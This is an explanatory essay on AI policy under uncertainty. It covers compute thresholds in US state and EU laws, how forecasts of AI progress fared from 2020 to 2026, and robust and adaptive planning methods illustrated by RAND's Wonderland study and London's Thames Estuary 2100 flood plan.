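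A breakthrough in efficiency would be more serious. Suppose a company with $50 billion in revenue builds the world's most capable model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and has never trained a larger one. It would have no obligations under any of the three laws, because the revenue test applies only to developers that have already passed the compute test. The revenue test helps when the compute threshold covers too many developers. If 200 models exceed the threshold by 2030, the test will spare their smaller developers most of the compliance work.

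A law could instead cover any company that develops general-purpose models and has large revenues, whatever compute it uses. A strong argument for this trigger is that it would keep working after almost any change in how companies build AI. But it would miss a well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything, and it would include companies whose models are harmless. It might be better to cover developers that meet either a compute or a revenue threshold, then let them show that their models pose little risk. The AI Act already lets developers above its compute threshold make that argument.

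Some duties depend less on what drives AI progress. New York State Senate (2026) requires large developers to send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and Illinois has a similar rule. This partly addresses Ord's concern about secrecy, since the duty can apply before a company releases a model, but the reports are confidential and so would not inform the public. Models trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations are exempt, even at companies the laws otherwise cover. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version, only encourages developers to report safety incidents involving such models.

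In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature recognised that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that it might then need to pass another law. Earlier drafts would have let the state's attorney general change the definitions directly. In the final version, the Department of Technology recommends changes and the Legislature has to adopt them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. This protects developers from an official extending the law without a vote, but it is slow. If a recommendation takes a year to become law, the compute needed for a given capability will have fallen by nearly two-thirds in that time, at Egan's rate. New York's new AI office can add reporting requirements by regulation, but the 10<sup>26</sup> figure is in the statute.

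As written, the European law is the most adaptable, because the Commission can both change its threshold and designate models by capability. But someone still has to notice that a small model has become dangerous, and developers are less likely to have tested smaller models thoroughly. California will soon have to consider how to adapt its law, since its Department of Technology must give the Legislature its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

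## How forecasts of AI progress fared as its drivers changed, 2020 to 2026

Lawmakers who update a compute threshold have to guess what will drive AI in a few years. People planning a school system or an army mostly need to know how capable AI will be by then, so a forecast of overall progress might serve them even if its drivers changed. Moore's law was such a forecast, because chips kept to it while engineers replaced most of the techniques behind it. Forecasts of AI since 2020 have a more mixed record, and forecasters who were right about the driver could still be badly wrong about the pace.

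### How a trend can outlast its methods

A smooth trend can come from a series of methods that each run out. Suppose a new method appears every two years and adds 2, 5, 6, 5 and 2 points to a technology's performance over five years, then adds nothing more. Total progress is 10 points every year, because in some years three methods are active and add 2 + 6 + 2 points, and in the others two are active and add 5 + 5. An expert on any one method would correctly predict that it was about to run out, and might wrongly conclude that progress would slow. Someone who knew nothing about the field and extended the trend line would make a better forecast.

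Researchers and investors also have more to gain from finding a new method as progress from the current one slows, which is a reason to expect new methods to arrive roughly on time.

The argument holds only if new methods arrive regularly and contribute similar gains, and the trend line can't be used to predict when one will be missing or unusually productive. If one method never appears, yearly progress falls to 8, 5, 4, 5 and 8 points in successive years before it recovers, while a method twice as productive as usual raises it to 12, 15, 16, 15 and 12.

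### Tests on the costs of older technologies

Researchers can check how often such surprises ruin a forecast. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each of 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. They fitted six formulas to the data up to a past date and compared each formula's predictions with what happened next. The formulas included a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles.

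Wright's law produced the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast. For the price of electricity from home solar panels, the expected error was a factor of two about a decade ahead and roughly a factor of five two decades ahead.

The two laws performed almost equally well because production usually grows exponentially too. If a product's cost falls 10% a year while its total production grows 30% a year, production doubles about every 2.6 years, and cost falls by about 24% in that time. "10% a year" and "24% per doubling" then describe the same data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested the two laws again and found that when one law's forecast had a large error, the other's usually had a similar one. An accurate cost forecast may therefore not show why the cost fell. The cause matters for policy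 because a government can make solar panels cheaper by buying them if production lowers cost, but not if cost simply falls with time.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how far to trust such a trend. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift, so that each year's surprise permanently shifts the path. If a forecaster estimates the drift from *m* yearly changes and predicts *t* years ahead, the expected squared error is roughly proportional to

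*t* + *t*²/*m*

The first term comes from surprises that accumulate, and the second from error in the estimated drift. When the drift is estimated from five yearly changes, the two terms add up to 1.2 for a one-year forecast and 100 for a twenty-year one, so the typical error is about nine times as large at twenty years (the square root of 100/1.2). Using sixteen changes instead of five makes the typical twenty-year error about a third smaller.

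Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 such forecasts for 53 technologies. Once they allowed for the fact that one year's surprise tends to carry over into the next, the errors grew with time much as the formula predicts. The trends for some technologies changed abruptly, but not often or severely enough to make forecasting useless. For solar modules, which cost $0.82 a watt in 2013, their method gives a median price of about 15 cents in 2030 and a 5% chance that the price would be no lower than in 2013. By 2024 modules sold for roughly 10 cents a watt, a faster fall than the median forecast but within the forecast's range.

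Farmer and Lafond's study is good evidence that trends often continue when methods change, but it has limits. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the 1960s would not have known which ones to drop. Faster-improving technologies were also more erratic, and AI has improved faster than nearly every technology in the data. A technology improving by about 10% a year typically varied by about 10 percentage points around that rate, while one improving by 50% varied by about 40.

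### Cotra's biological anchors

The unit cost of a transistor is easy to define, but there is no historical data on the cost of human-level AI. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, instead used training compute in a five-step method to estimate when AI would become capable enough to transform the economy.

1. Estimate how much training compute such a system would need with the methods of 2020. Cotra took several guesses from biology. Most started from the computing power of a human brain and varied in how far ahead the system would have to learn to plan, from seconds to years. The most extreme guess counted all the computation in animal brains over the whole of evolution. A weighted average of the guesses came out about twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3.
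2. Estimate how fast better algorithms would reduce that requirement.
3. Estimate how fast compute would get cheaper.
4. Estimate how much companies would be willing to spend on one training run.
5. Find the year in which the affordable compute meets the requirement.

The method gave an answer of around 2050. It treats compute as the main driver of AI progress and counts every improvement in technique as a reduction in the compute needed. AI forecasters call this combined measure of compute and technique *effective compute*, which economists would call a productivity-adjusted input.

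Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares these assumptions with later data from Epoch AI. Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times a year. The amount of compute grew 3.6 times a year, somewhat faster than she expected, partly because developers made training runs longer. She expected better algorithms to make compute 1.3 times as productive each year, but they made it about 3.0 times as productive. On a logarithmic scale, underestimating algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three-quarters of the total error.

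Growth of 3.6 times a year takes about 22 years to cover twelve orders of magnitude, and growth of 10.7 times a year takes about 12. Cotra's date was later than the 22-year figure implies because Cotra assumed that spending could not keep growing so fast.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study of six image-recognition programs. In that study, the compute needed to match the 2012 ImageNet winner halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers make faster progress on a narrow test than they would on general ability. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones, so she had adjusted in the wrong direction. She had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other, and the blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out at the time that she had therefore "spent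 time on the wrong things".

Epoch AI's figures support the claim that Cotra chose a useful driver and greatly underestimated how fast it would grow. Astral Codex Ten draws a more encouraging conclusion. When the analyst John Crox put those figures into a successor to Cotra's model, the forecast date moved to 2030, close to what many people now expect. This agreement doesn't show that the model predicted correctly, because current expectations could be wrong too, and some forecasters formed them with the help of models like this one.

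Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected that some new approach would make the calculation irrelevant, as the aeroplane did for calculations about balloons. Astral Codex Ten replies that no such break has occurred, and counts reasoning models as only a kink in the trend. That conclusion depends partly on how the model classifies new methods. Any method that gives the same result for less compute appears as algorithmic progress, so only one that could not be compared with the old methods at all would count as a break. In a 2022 review, Lin doubted that that year's designs would ever scale up to human-level AI. Developers have since got much further with modified versions of those designs, which weakens Lin's objection but does not fully answer it.

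### Forecasts with scores

Forecasts over shorter periods are easier to check. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches machine learning at Berkeley, launched a contest in which paid forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four *benchmarks*, or standard tests. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best score at the time was 6.9%. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025. The best score reached 50.3% on the day in June 2022 when the first forecasts fell due.

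The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, expecting a score of 57% when the result was about 68%. Progress was slower than they expected on recognising images altered to fool the program.

A change of method explains much of the forecasting error on MATH. The test's creators had found that larger models did hardly any better on it, and concluded that progress would need new algorithms. Google then took a large language model, trained it further on mathematical text, had it write out its steps, and chose the most common of its many answers to each problem. A forecaster who extrapolated the earlier trend could not have foreseen this, though one who allowed for a wider range of outcomes would have scored better.

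The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022 with 169 people, some of them experts on the questions and others *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 questions with known answers. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened in AI.

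| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These forecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, so they were not cautious about technology in general. Superforecasters expected it to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still did not clearly beat the rule. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which suits such a rule.

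Forecasters who follow AI closely have since predicted benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI describes a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
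| Cybench, computer-security contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, which even these enthusiasts underestimated by almost half. People who expected human-level machines before 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found no relation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. A good record over one year is therefore little help in deciding whose forecasts for 2040 to believe.

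*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, erred in the opposite direction by predicting faster progress than occurred in 2025. It describes AI systems that take over AI research and become far more capable than people within about two years. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted speed. The figure is 75% if each prediction counts equally, because seven of the fifteen were about compute and those were fairly accurate.

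The group had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best system at that point scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than in the scenario. The scenario's leading company is worth $2.5 trillion in 2026. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading that November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

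After this mixed report, the group brought forward its main forecast, which is for when a leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### Errors about pace and errors about cause

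These scores mostly concern how fast AI improved. Several forecasters also gave their reasons or predicted the inputs, so their views on what drove the improvement can be checked separately.

| Forecast | Pace | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Much too slow | Right about compute, underestimated algorithms |
| Steinhardt's own forecast for June 2023 | About right | Mostly right, but left out larger training datasets |
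| Metaculus tournament | Too slow on benchmarks | Overestimated compute |
| *AI 2027*, for 2025 | Too fast | About right on compute, overestimated AI's help with research |

In 2022 Steinhardt entered his own forecasting contest and wrote down where he expected the next year's gains on the MATH benchmark to come from. His total was close because two errors roughly cancelled out. He forgot that developers would train larger models on more data, and he counted on more further training on mathematics than the record-holding model received.

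*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* covers predictions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The predictions showed no bias overall, but they were too low for benchmarks and too high for compute. The forecasters had therefore underestimated how much developers would get out of each unit of compute, an error not visible in the overall average. A government that made the same mistake would overestimate how much it could control AI progress by controlling chips.

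### Reasoning models bend the trend

A benchmark is no longer useful for measuring progress once models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI therefore combines several dozen benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The index provides the clearest test so far of whether the overall trend in AI progress continues when its driver changes.

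The earlier rate of AI progress did not hold after reasoning models appeared. An early Epoch AI estimate puts progress before April 2024 at about 8 points a year. Extending that rate from Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have predicted a best score of 146 in June 2026, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162. In Epoch AI's later analysis, the frontier advanced 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

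Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of capability, used each curve to predict the following six months, then repeated the test with more data. On three of the measures, a single straight line did poorly, and the best description was one line for reasoning models and a separate, flatter line for the rest. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks that allowed only five attempts and no tools, showed no acceleration.

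They could not say exactly which change was responsible, because within a few months developers had begun to use more inference compute, train more heavily with reinforcement learning, and have models write out their reasoning. Several other curves fitted almost as well, including some that steepen continuously, and these give very different forecasts for 2030.

The new trend line then held for about two years. Extending it from o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, gives a score of about 167 for November 2026. That month Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it soon afterwards. The seven-point gap is about half a year of progress at the recent rate and is larger than the usual error in measuring one model, but two models released within weeks of each other are not enough to show that the trend has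 changed again.

### Why mathematics went fastest

All three measures that accelerated depend heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check many answers in these subjects, so reinforcement learning should have helped most there.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest part of FrontierMath early in 2026, and its Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026). In November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). A count on the forum LessWrong, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been solved in six months, more than were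 solved between 1992 and 2025.

Someone who knew in late 2024 that reasoning models were the new driver of AI progress, and that they learn best from answers a computer can check, could have predicted that mathematics would move ahead of, say, legal advice. No trend line drawn in 2022 pointed to this. Knowing the driver may therefore be most useful for predicting which subjects will advance fastest. Extending a trend estimates the average, which can hide very large differences between subjects.

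### AI that does AI research

People supply every driver considered so far. If AI systems begin to do the research themselves, progress will also drive further progress. In the invented example, a new method arrived every two years and performance rose 10 points a year. If AI systems found a new method every year, performance would rise 20 points a year, and the better systems might then find methods even faster. A forecast based on the pace of human researchers would be far too low.

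Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude also wrote over 90% of the code Anthropic added in September, and each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

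These figures don't measure how much faster research goes. Anthropic's own models rated who had led the work, which is partly a matter of judgement. If Claude did 26% of a fixed amount of work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. At 90%, the speed-up would be ten times, so most of the effect would come after Claude was already doing most of the work. In practice, cheap labour could increase the speed-up by letting a company try ideas it would never have assigned to a person, but waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips reduces it.

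Code output is a worse guide to how fast research is moving. If research had sped up anywhere near 45 times, the capabilities index should have risen much faster by now, but it has risen at most somewhat faster than before.

Direct measurements are few and already old. AI Futures Project cites a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. It also cites a later survey of Anthropic's technical staff, whose median estimate was that AI doubled their coding speed. AI Futures Project thought this implied much less than a doubling of overall research speed, because compute would still limit experiments. In *AI 2027*, AI makes research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The rise from 1% to 26% in six months suggests that this driver is growing very quickly, but nobody has yet shown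 how much of AI's recent progress it explains.

### Patel and Erdil

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was the speed of progress in mathematics. Epoch AI quotes his earlier remark that models were becoming impressive as fast as the optimists predicted, but useful only as fast as the sceptics predicted.

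Two weeks later Patel hosted a debate that included Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, resulting in AI better than any human expert, at about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil has long expected a slower transition than most people in the field. Epoch AI explains that this is because he thinks benchmarks reveal less about how close AI is to replacing people, not because he expects slow progress on them. He has also argued that research depends on experiments, so a company with unlimited artificial researchers would soon run short of compute.

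Part of the gap between the forecasts comes from definitions, since full automation includes physical work and matching the best experts doesn't have to. The rest depends largely on how much AI research resembles mathematics. A mathematician needs little besides thought, and a computer can check a formal proof. An AI researcher can also check some results automatically, such as whether a program runs faster, but often has to train a large model to learn whether an idea works. The results in mathematics are therefore strong evidence that AI can supply ideas of the highest quality, but much weaker evidence that AI research is short of ideas. Erdil's 20% is still a high probability for an event within about two years, and a government could reasonably act on either forecast.

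### Four scenarios and two readings of history

In its study of AI up to 2030, the OECD describes four scenarios without choosing between them, and holds that the evidence cannot rule out any of them (summarised in Pathak (2026), *Growth trajectory of AI is highly uncertain through 2030*).

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much help |
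| Progress slows | Do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days |
| Progress continues | Do many professional computer tasks that take people a month |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at most or all kinds of thinking |

The experts the OECD consulted had little confidence in their own predictions, mainly because they did not know whether the recent drivers of progress would keep working. The study lists ten uncertainties, including whether pre-training and reasoning will continue to bring gains, whether AI can learn to remember and keep learning, and how much AI will contribute to its own development.

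The study appeared early in 2026. Its first scenario assumes that capabilities stay near the level of that time, when the best score on Epoch AI's index was about 156. That now looks too low, because the best score had reached 174 by November. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the scenario describes. The OECD attached no probabilities to its four scenarios, so nobody can score the study as a forecast, and readers may wrongly assume that the scenarios are equally likely.

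Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes like these are less about the technology than about how to interpret the history of technological change. They divide participants into "transformationalists", who think continued development is bound to change society profoundly, and sceptics, who doubt it for various reasons. The camps disagree about whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead people can sensibly predict, and what path technologies usually follow. Fisher and Severini place a heavy burden of proof on the transformationalists, and warn that belief in their position encourages companies and countries to race.

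They are right that no dataset can show which past technologies AI resembles. But Patel changed his forecast within a year because of particular results, so evidence about the technology still matters to some of the people involved. It has had less effect on which past technologies they compare AI to. Electric motors took about forty years to transform factories, mostly because owners had to rebuild and reorganise them. Someone who relies on that comparison will expect even extremely capable AI to have slow effects, while a transformationalist will answer that AI could also do the reorganising.

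## Planning methods for deep uncertainty

Patel and Erdil may not settle their disagreement about AI research for years, and governments have to set policy in the meantime. The traditional method, which dates largely from the 1950s, is to ask experts how likely each possible future is, put their answers into a model, and choose the policy with the best average result. This suits an insurer with good records. When experts disagree about the model itself, Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, expects that people will either fail to agree on the assumptions and decide nothing, or adopt a plan that fails once events depart from the forecast.

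The main alternative came from RAND in the early 1990s. Lempert and Popper were working on climate change and on eastern Europe's move from communism to markets, while their colleague Steven Bankes was asking how an imperfect computer model could be useful. They began looking for a *robust strategy*, one that does acceptably well across many possible futures, instead of the best strategy for a single predicted future.

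### Robust decision making

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) used the method to ask what governments should do over the next ten years to have both economic growth and a healthy environment throughout the twenty-first century. They listed the policies governments could choose, the uncertainties outside governments' control, the measures people might use to judge the outcome, and the possible relationships between these. A simple simulation called Wonderland then calculated how a rich North and a poor South would fare until 2100 under any combination. They used it to explore futures as varied as possible, not to forecast, and preferred including a few impossible futures to leaving out one that mattered.

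They compared policies by their *regret*, which measures how much worse a policy does than the best one available in the same future:

regret = result of the best policy in that future − result of this policy

A policy can have low regret in a terrible future if nothing else would have done better.

The first candidates were 16 fixed strategies. Each sped up the yearly fall in pollution per unit of economic output by 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points in each region. Speeding it up by one point in both regions looked very good when the team considered only conditions in the North. When they counted the whole world and gave weight to the environment, the same strategy failed badly in futures where the economy grew faster than pollution per unit fell. Larger efforts did better in those futures but wasted money in futures where little intervention was needed. All 16 strategies failed on at least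 one measure in a wide range of futures.

Lempert and colleagues therefore revised the candidates. They designed a strategy that set a pollution target for 2010 and adjusted policy every year to reach it. A computer search for futures that would make this strategy fail found one in which cleaner production cost the South about ten times as much as in the past, so that meeting the target wrecked its economy. They then added an escape clause that let governments relax the target if it cost more than 1% of GDP a year. They called the new version Safety Valve.

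Safety Valve still failed in 51 of 2,278 simulated futures. In the worst of them, unchecked pollution led to waves of epidemics in the South. The strategy that did best across those 51 futures enforced its targets whatever they cost. The team brought in probabilities only at this point. They calculated how likely the 51 futures would have to be before a government should switch to the stricter strategy, rather than asking experts how likely they were. Each would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the other futures, giving the 51 a combined probability of about 19%, compared with 2% if all the futures were equally likely. Officials who cannot agree on whether the true probability is 3% or 10% can still agree that it is below 19%, and choose Safety Valve.

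Finally, the team asked RAND colleagues to imagine surprises that might defeat the strategy. The colleagues suggested a sudden technological advance, a global epidemic, and a generation that lived in virtual worlds and cared about nothing familiar to us. The technological advance made the most difference. With it included, the failing futures needed to be only about five times as likely as the others to justify switching strategies. Lempert and colleagues offered this as a demonstration, not environmental advice, because Wonderland was too simple to include policies on education or scientific research.

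### A regret table for AI policy

This small example uses the same steps, with invented numbers. Suppose a government wants to reduce the harm that hostile groups could do with AI, and can afford only one of three policies. It can control the sale of chips, control who may use the most capable models, or build general defences such as better computer security and earlier detection of disease outbreaks. It does not know whether progress in the AI systems these groups use will come from training compute, distillation from stronger models, or new algorithms that need few chips and no stronger model to copy. The table gives the harm each policy would avoid, in points, with its regret in brackets.

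| | Training compute | Distillation | New algorithms | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control chips | 90 (0) | 25 (55) | 10 (50) | 55 |
| Control model access | 60 (30) | 80 (0) | 10 (50) | 50 |
| Build general defences | 50 (40) | 50 (30) | 60 (0) | 40 |

For example, if distillation turns out to be the driver, chip controls avoid 25 points of harm while access controls would have avoided 80, so the regret from choosing chip controls is 55 points.

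Suppose the government's forecasters give training compute a 60% chance and each of the others 20%. Chip controls then avoid 61 points of harm on average, access controls 54 and general defences 52. This ranking is the reverse of the ranking by maximum regret, which is smallest for general defences and largest for chip controls.

The ranking also depends on which futures the table includes. Without the column for new algorithms, the largest regret for access controls falls from 50 to 30, and access controls replace general defences as the policy with the smallest maximum regret. If only the column for training compute remains, chip controls rank first with zero regret.

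As with Safety Valve, the government can work out what it would have to believe to choose a particular policy. If the other two drivers are equally likely, chip controls do best on average when the chance that training compute is the driver is above about 48%.

The government can also revise the candidate policies. If half the money buys half the effect, splitting the budget equally between access controls and general defences avoids 55, 65 and 35 points in the three futures. The largest regret is then 35, which is lower than for any single policy.

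### Adaptive pathways

Dividing the money is still a fixed plan. An *adaptive plan* specifies in advance what to watch and which observations will change the action. The philosopher John Dewey argued in 1927 that governments should treat policies as experiments, and Collingridge similarly advised keeping decisions correctable. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) turned adaptive planning into a ten-step procedure.

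Planners first define success precisely enough to test. For each possible action, they then estimate the conditions under which it will stop meeting that definition. Haasnoot and colleagues call the date when this happens the action's "sell-by date", and it comes sooner in some futures than in others. A *signpost* is something the planners monitor, such as sea level, and a *trigger* is the value at which they must begin the next action. The trigger has to come well before the old action fails, because the new one has a *lead time*, the time people need to approve it, pay for it and build it. If conditions change at a steady rate,

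trigger = limit of the current action − rate of change × lead time

Suppose a sea wall can cope with 50 cm of sea-level rise, and replacing it takes 20 years. If the sea rises 1 cm a year, work must begin when it has risen 30 cm. If it rises 2 cm a year, work must begin at 10 cm. So planners need a reasonable idea of how fast the sea could rise, even though they don't need to know when it will reach a given height.

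Haasnoot and colleagues tried the procedure on the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that supplies fresh water in droughts. They estimated that current policy would be adequate for about 30 years and modest improvements would add about 10 more. Raising the lake's level by 10 cm with existing structures would be enough until the 2050s. Raising it by 1.1 metres would be enough until at least 2100, but would cost much more and damage shallow-water habitats. They drew these choices like a metro map, on which each line is an action that ends when it is no longer adequate, and each station is a chance to change to another.

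The map showed that the expensive work could wait, provided the government kept it possible. The government could restrict building on land that a higher lake would affect, and design sluices for a higher water level whenever they needed replacing anyway. People who trusted government control, put nature first or preferred markets would eventually choose different routes, but all could accept using water more efficiently as an early step.

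The sell-by dates were rough and depended on the definition of success. Later modelling suggested that current policy could last about 50 years instead of 30 if the country accepted a water shortage once every ten years. Haasnoot and colleagues note that politicians sometimes prefer to keep such targets vague, which makes it hard to tell whether an action has failed. Some signposts also respond too slowly to be useful. River floods vary so much from year to year that a real increase in the largest ones may take decades to detect.

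### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London has used an adaptive flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, since 2012. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river, closes to keep out dangerously high tides. Together with walls and embankments, it protects 1.42 million people and £321 billion of property. The plan originally allowed for a sea-level rise of 90 cm by 2100, with options for up to 2.7 metres.

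The Thames Barrier will probably become inadequate because it has to close too often, well before the sea is high enough to flow over it. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that very frequent closures would leave too little time for maintenance and make the gates less reliable. By early 2021 the Barrier was nearing its 200th closure in almost 40 years, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021). Fifty of those closures came in the winter of 2013–14. Raising the walls upstream extends the Barrier's life because operators can then let more high tides through.

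The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and revises the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The ten indicators include sea level, river flows and the number of people living on the flood plain. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) gives a possible sea level rise of up to 1.15 metres. Hatchwell (2021), in *Key findings from the Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 monitoring review*, reports that the sea had risen 3.6 mm a year since 1990, compared with a baseline trend of 1.4 mm.

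The Environment Agency brought two deadlines forward in 2023, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* and the London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023).

| | Original deadline | Deadline since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide how to replace or upgrade the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
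| Complete the replacement or upgrade | 2070 | 2070 |

The agency still expects the Barrier to last until 2070, so making the decision earlier effectively lengthens the lead time from 20 years to 30. The agency is keeping every replacement option open until it decides.

The revision drew on measurements and on improved climate models, which the Environment Agency cited as a reason for raising the upstream defences sooner. If the sea kept rising at 3.6 mm a year from 1990, it would rise only about 40 cm by 2100, far less than 1.15 metres. An adaptive plan with long lead times therefore still relies on forecasts, although officials can correct it when the forecasts change.

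Funding is a separate problem. PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* reports that the plan's estimated cost has risen by about 50% since 2012 and that it is unclear where the money would come from. The plan's advisory group asked the government for long-term funding and for legal force in planning decisions, according to UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group*. Without these, officials can fail to act even if they reach a trigger on time.

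The agency has kept up its reviews, and in August 2026 it published a summary of the third, the fifteen-year monitoring review. This is good evidence that a government can run an adaptive plan for well over a decade and change its dates when conditions change. It is too early to conclude that London will be safer or spend less than under a fixed plan, because the hardest decision, on the Barrier itself, is still to come, and nobody can observe the same city under both plans.

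Sea level rise is also visible unusually early, while AI can change within months. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model in about four months, and few legislatures can change a law that fast. The rate of change multiplied by the lead time can therefore exceed the limit, so a government would have to act before any change was visible. Officials would need to shorten the lead time, for instance by having the necessary powers put into law in advance, because better monitoring cannot solve this problem.

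They would also have to set the trigger well. Mengesha points out that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the rules, while missed alarms let harm build up. Monitoring also costs money every year, and if funding lapses, it can shrink to occasional checks that don't provide any warning.

### The value of waiting

An adaptive plan postpones some decisions on purpose. *Real-options analysis* estimates the value of this delay, using methods economists first developed for financial options. A financial option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later at a fixed price. Similarly, a government that has not yet built something can still choose whether to build it, and gives up that choice when it spends the money.

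Suppose a system for tracking AI chips costs 100 and the government cannot recover the money. The system is worth 180 if compute remains a key driver and 40 if it does not, and the two are equally likely. Its average value is 110, so building it now gives an average gain of 10. If the government waits a year, it will know which case it is in, but the delay reduces the system's value by a tenth. It then builds only if compute is still a key driver, when the system is worth 162 and the gain is 62. There is a one-in-two chance of this, so waiting gives an average gain of 31, about three times as much as building now.

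Now suppose that, if compute remains a key driver, there is a 30% chance that somebody uses untracked chips during that year to do permanent damage worth 400. The system would have prevented it. The average gain from waiting becomes

½ × (62 − 0.3 × 400) = −29

Building now still gives a gain of 10, so waiting is a mistake, even though the government would learn just as much. With these figures, it should build at once if the chance of the damage is above about 10%.

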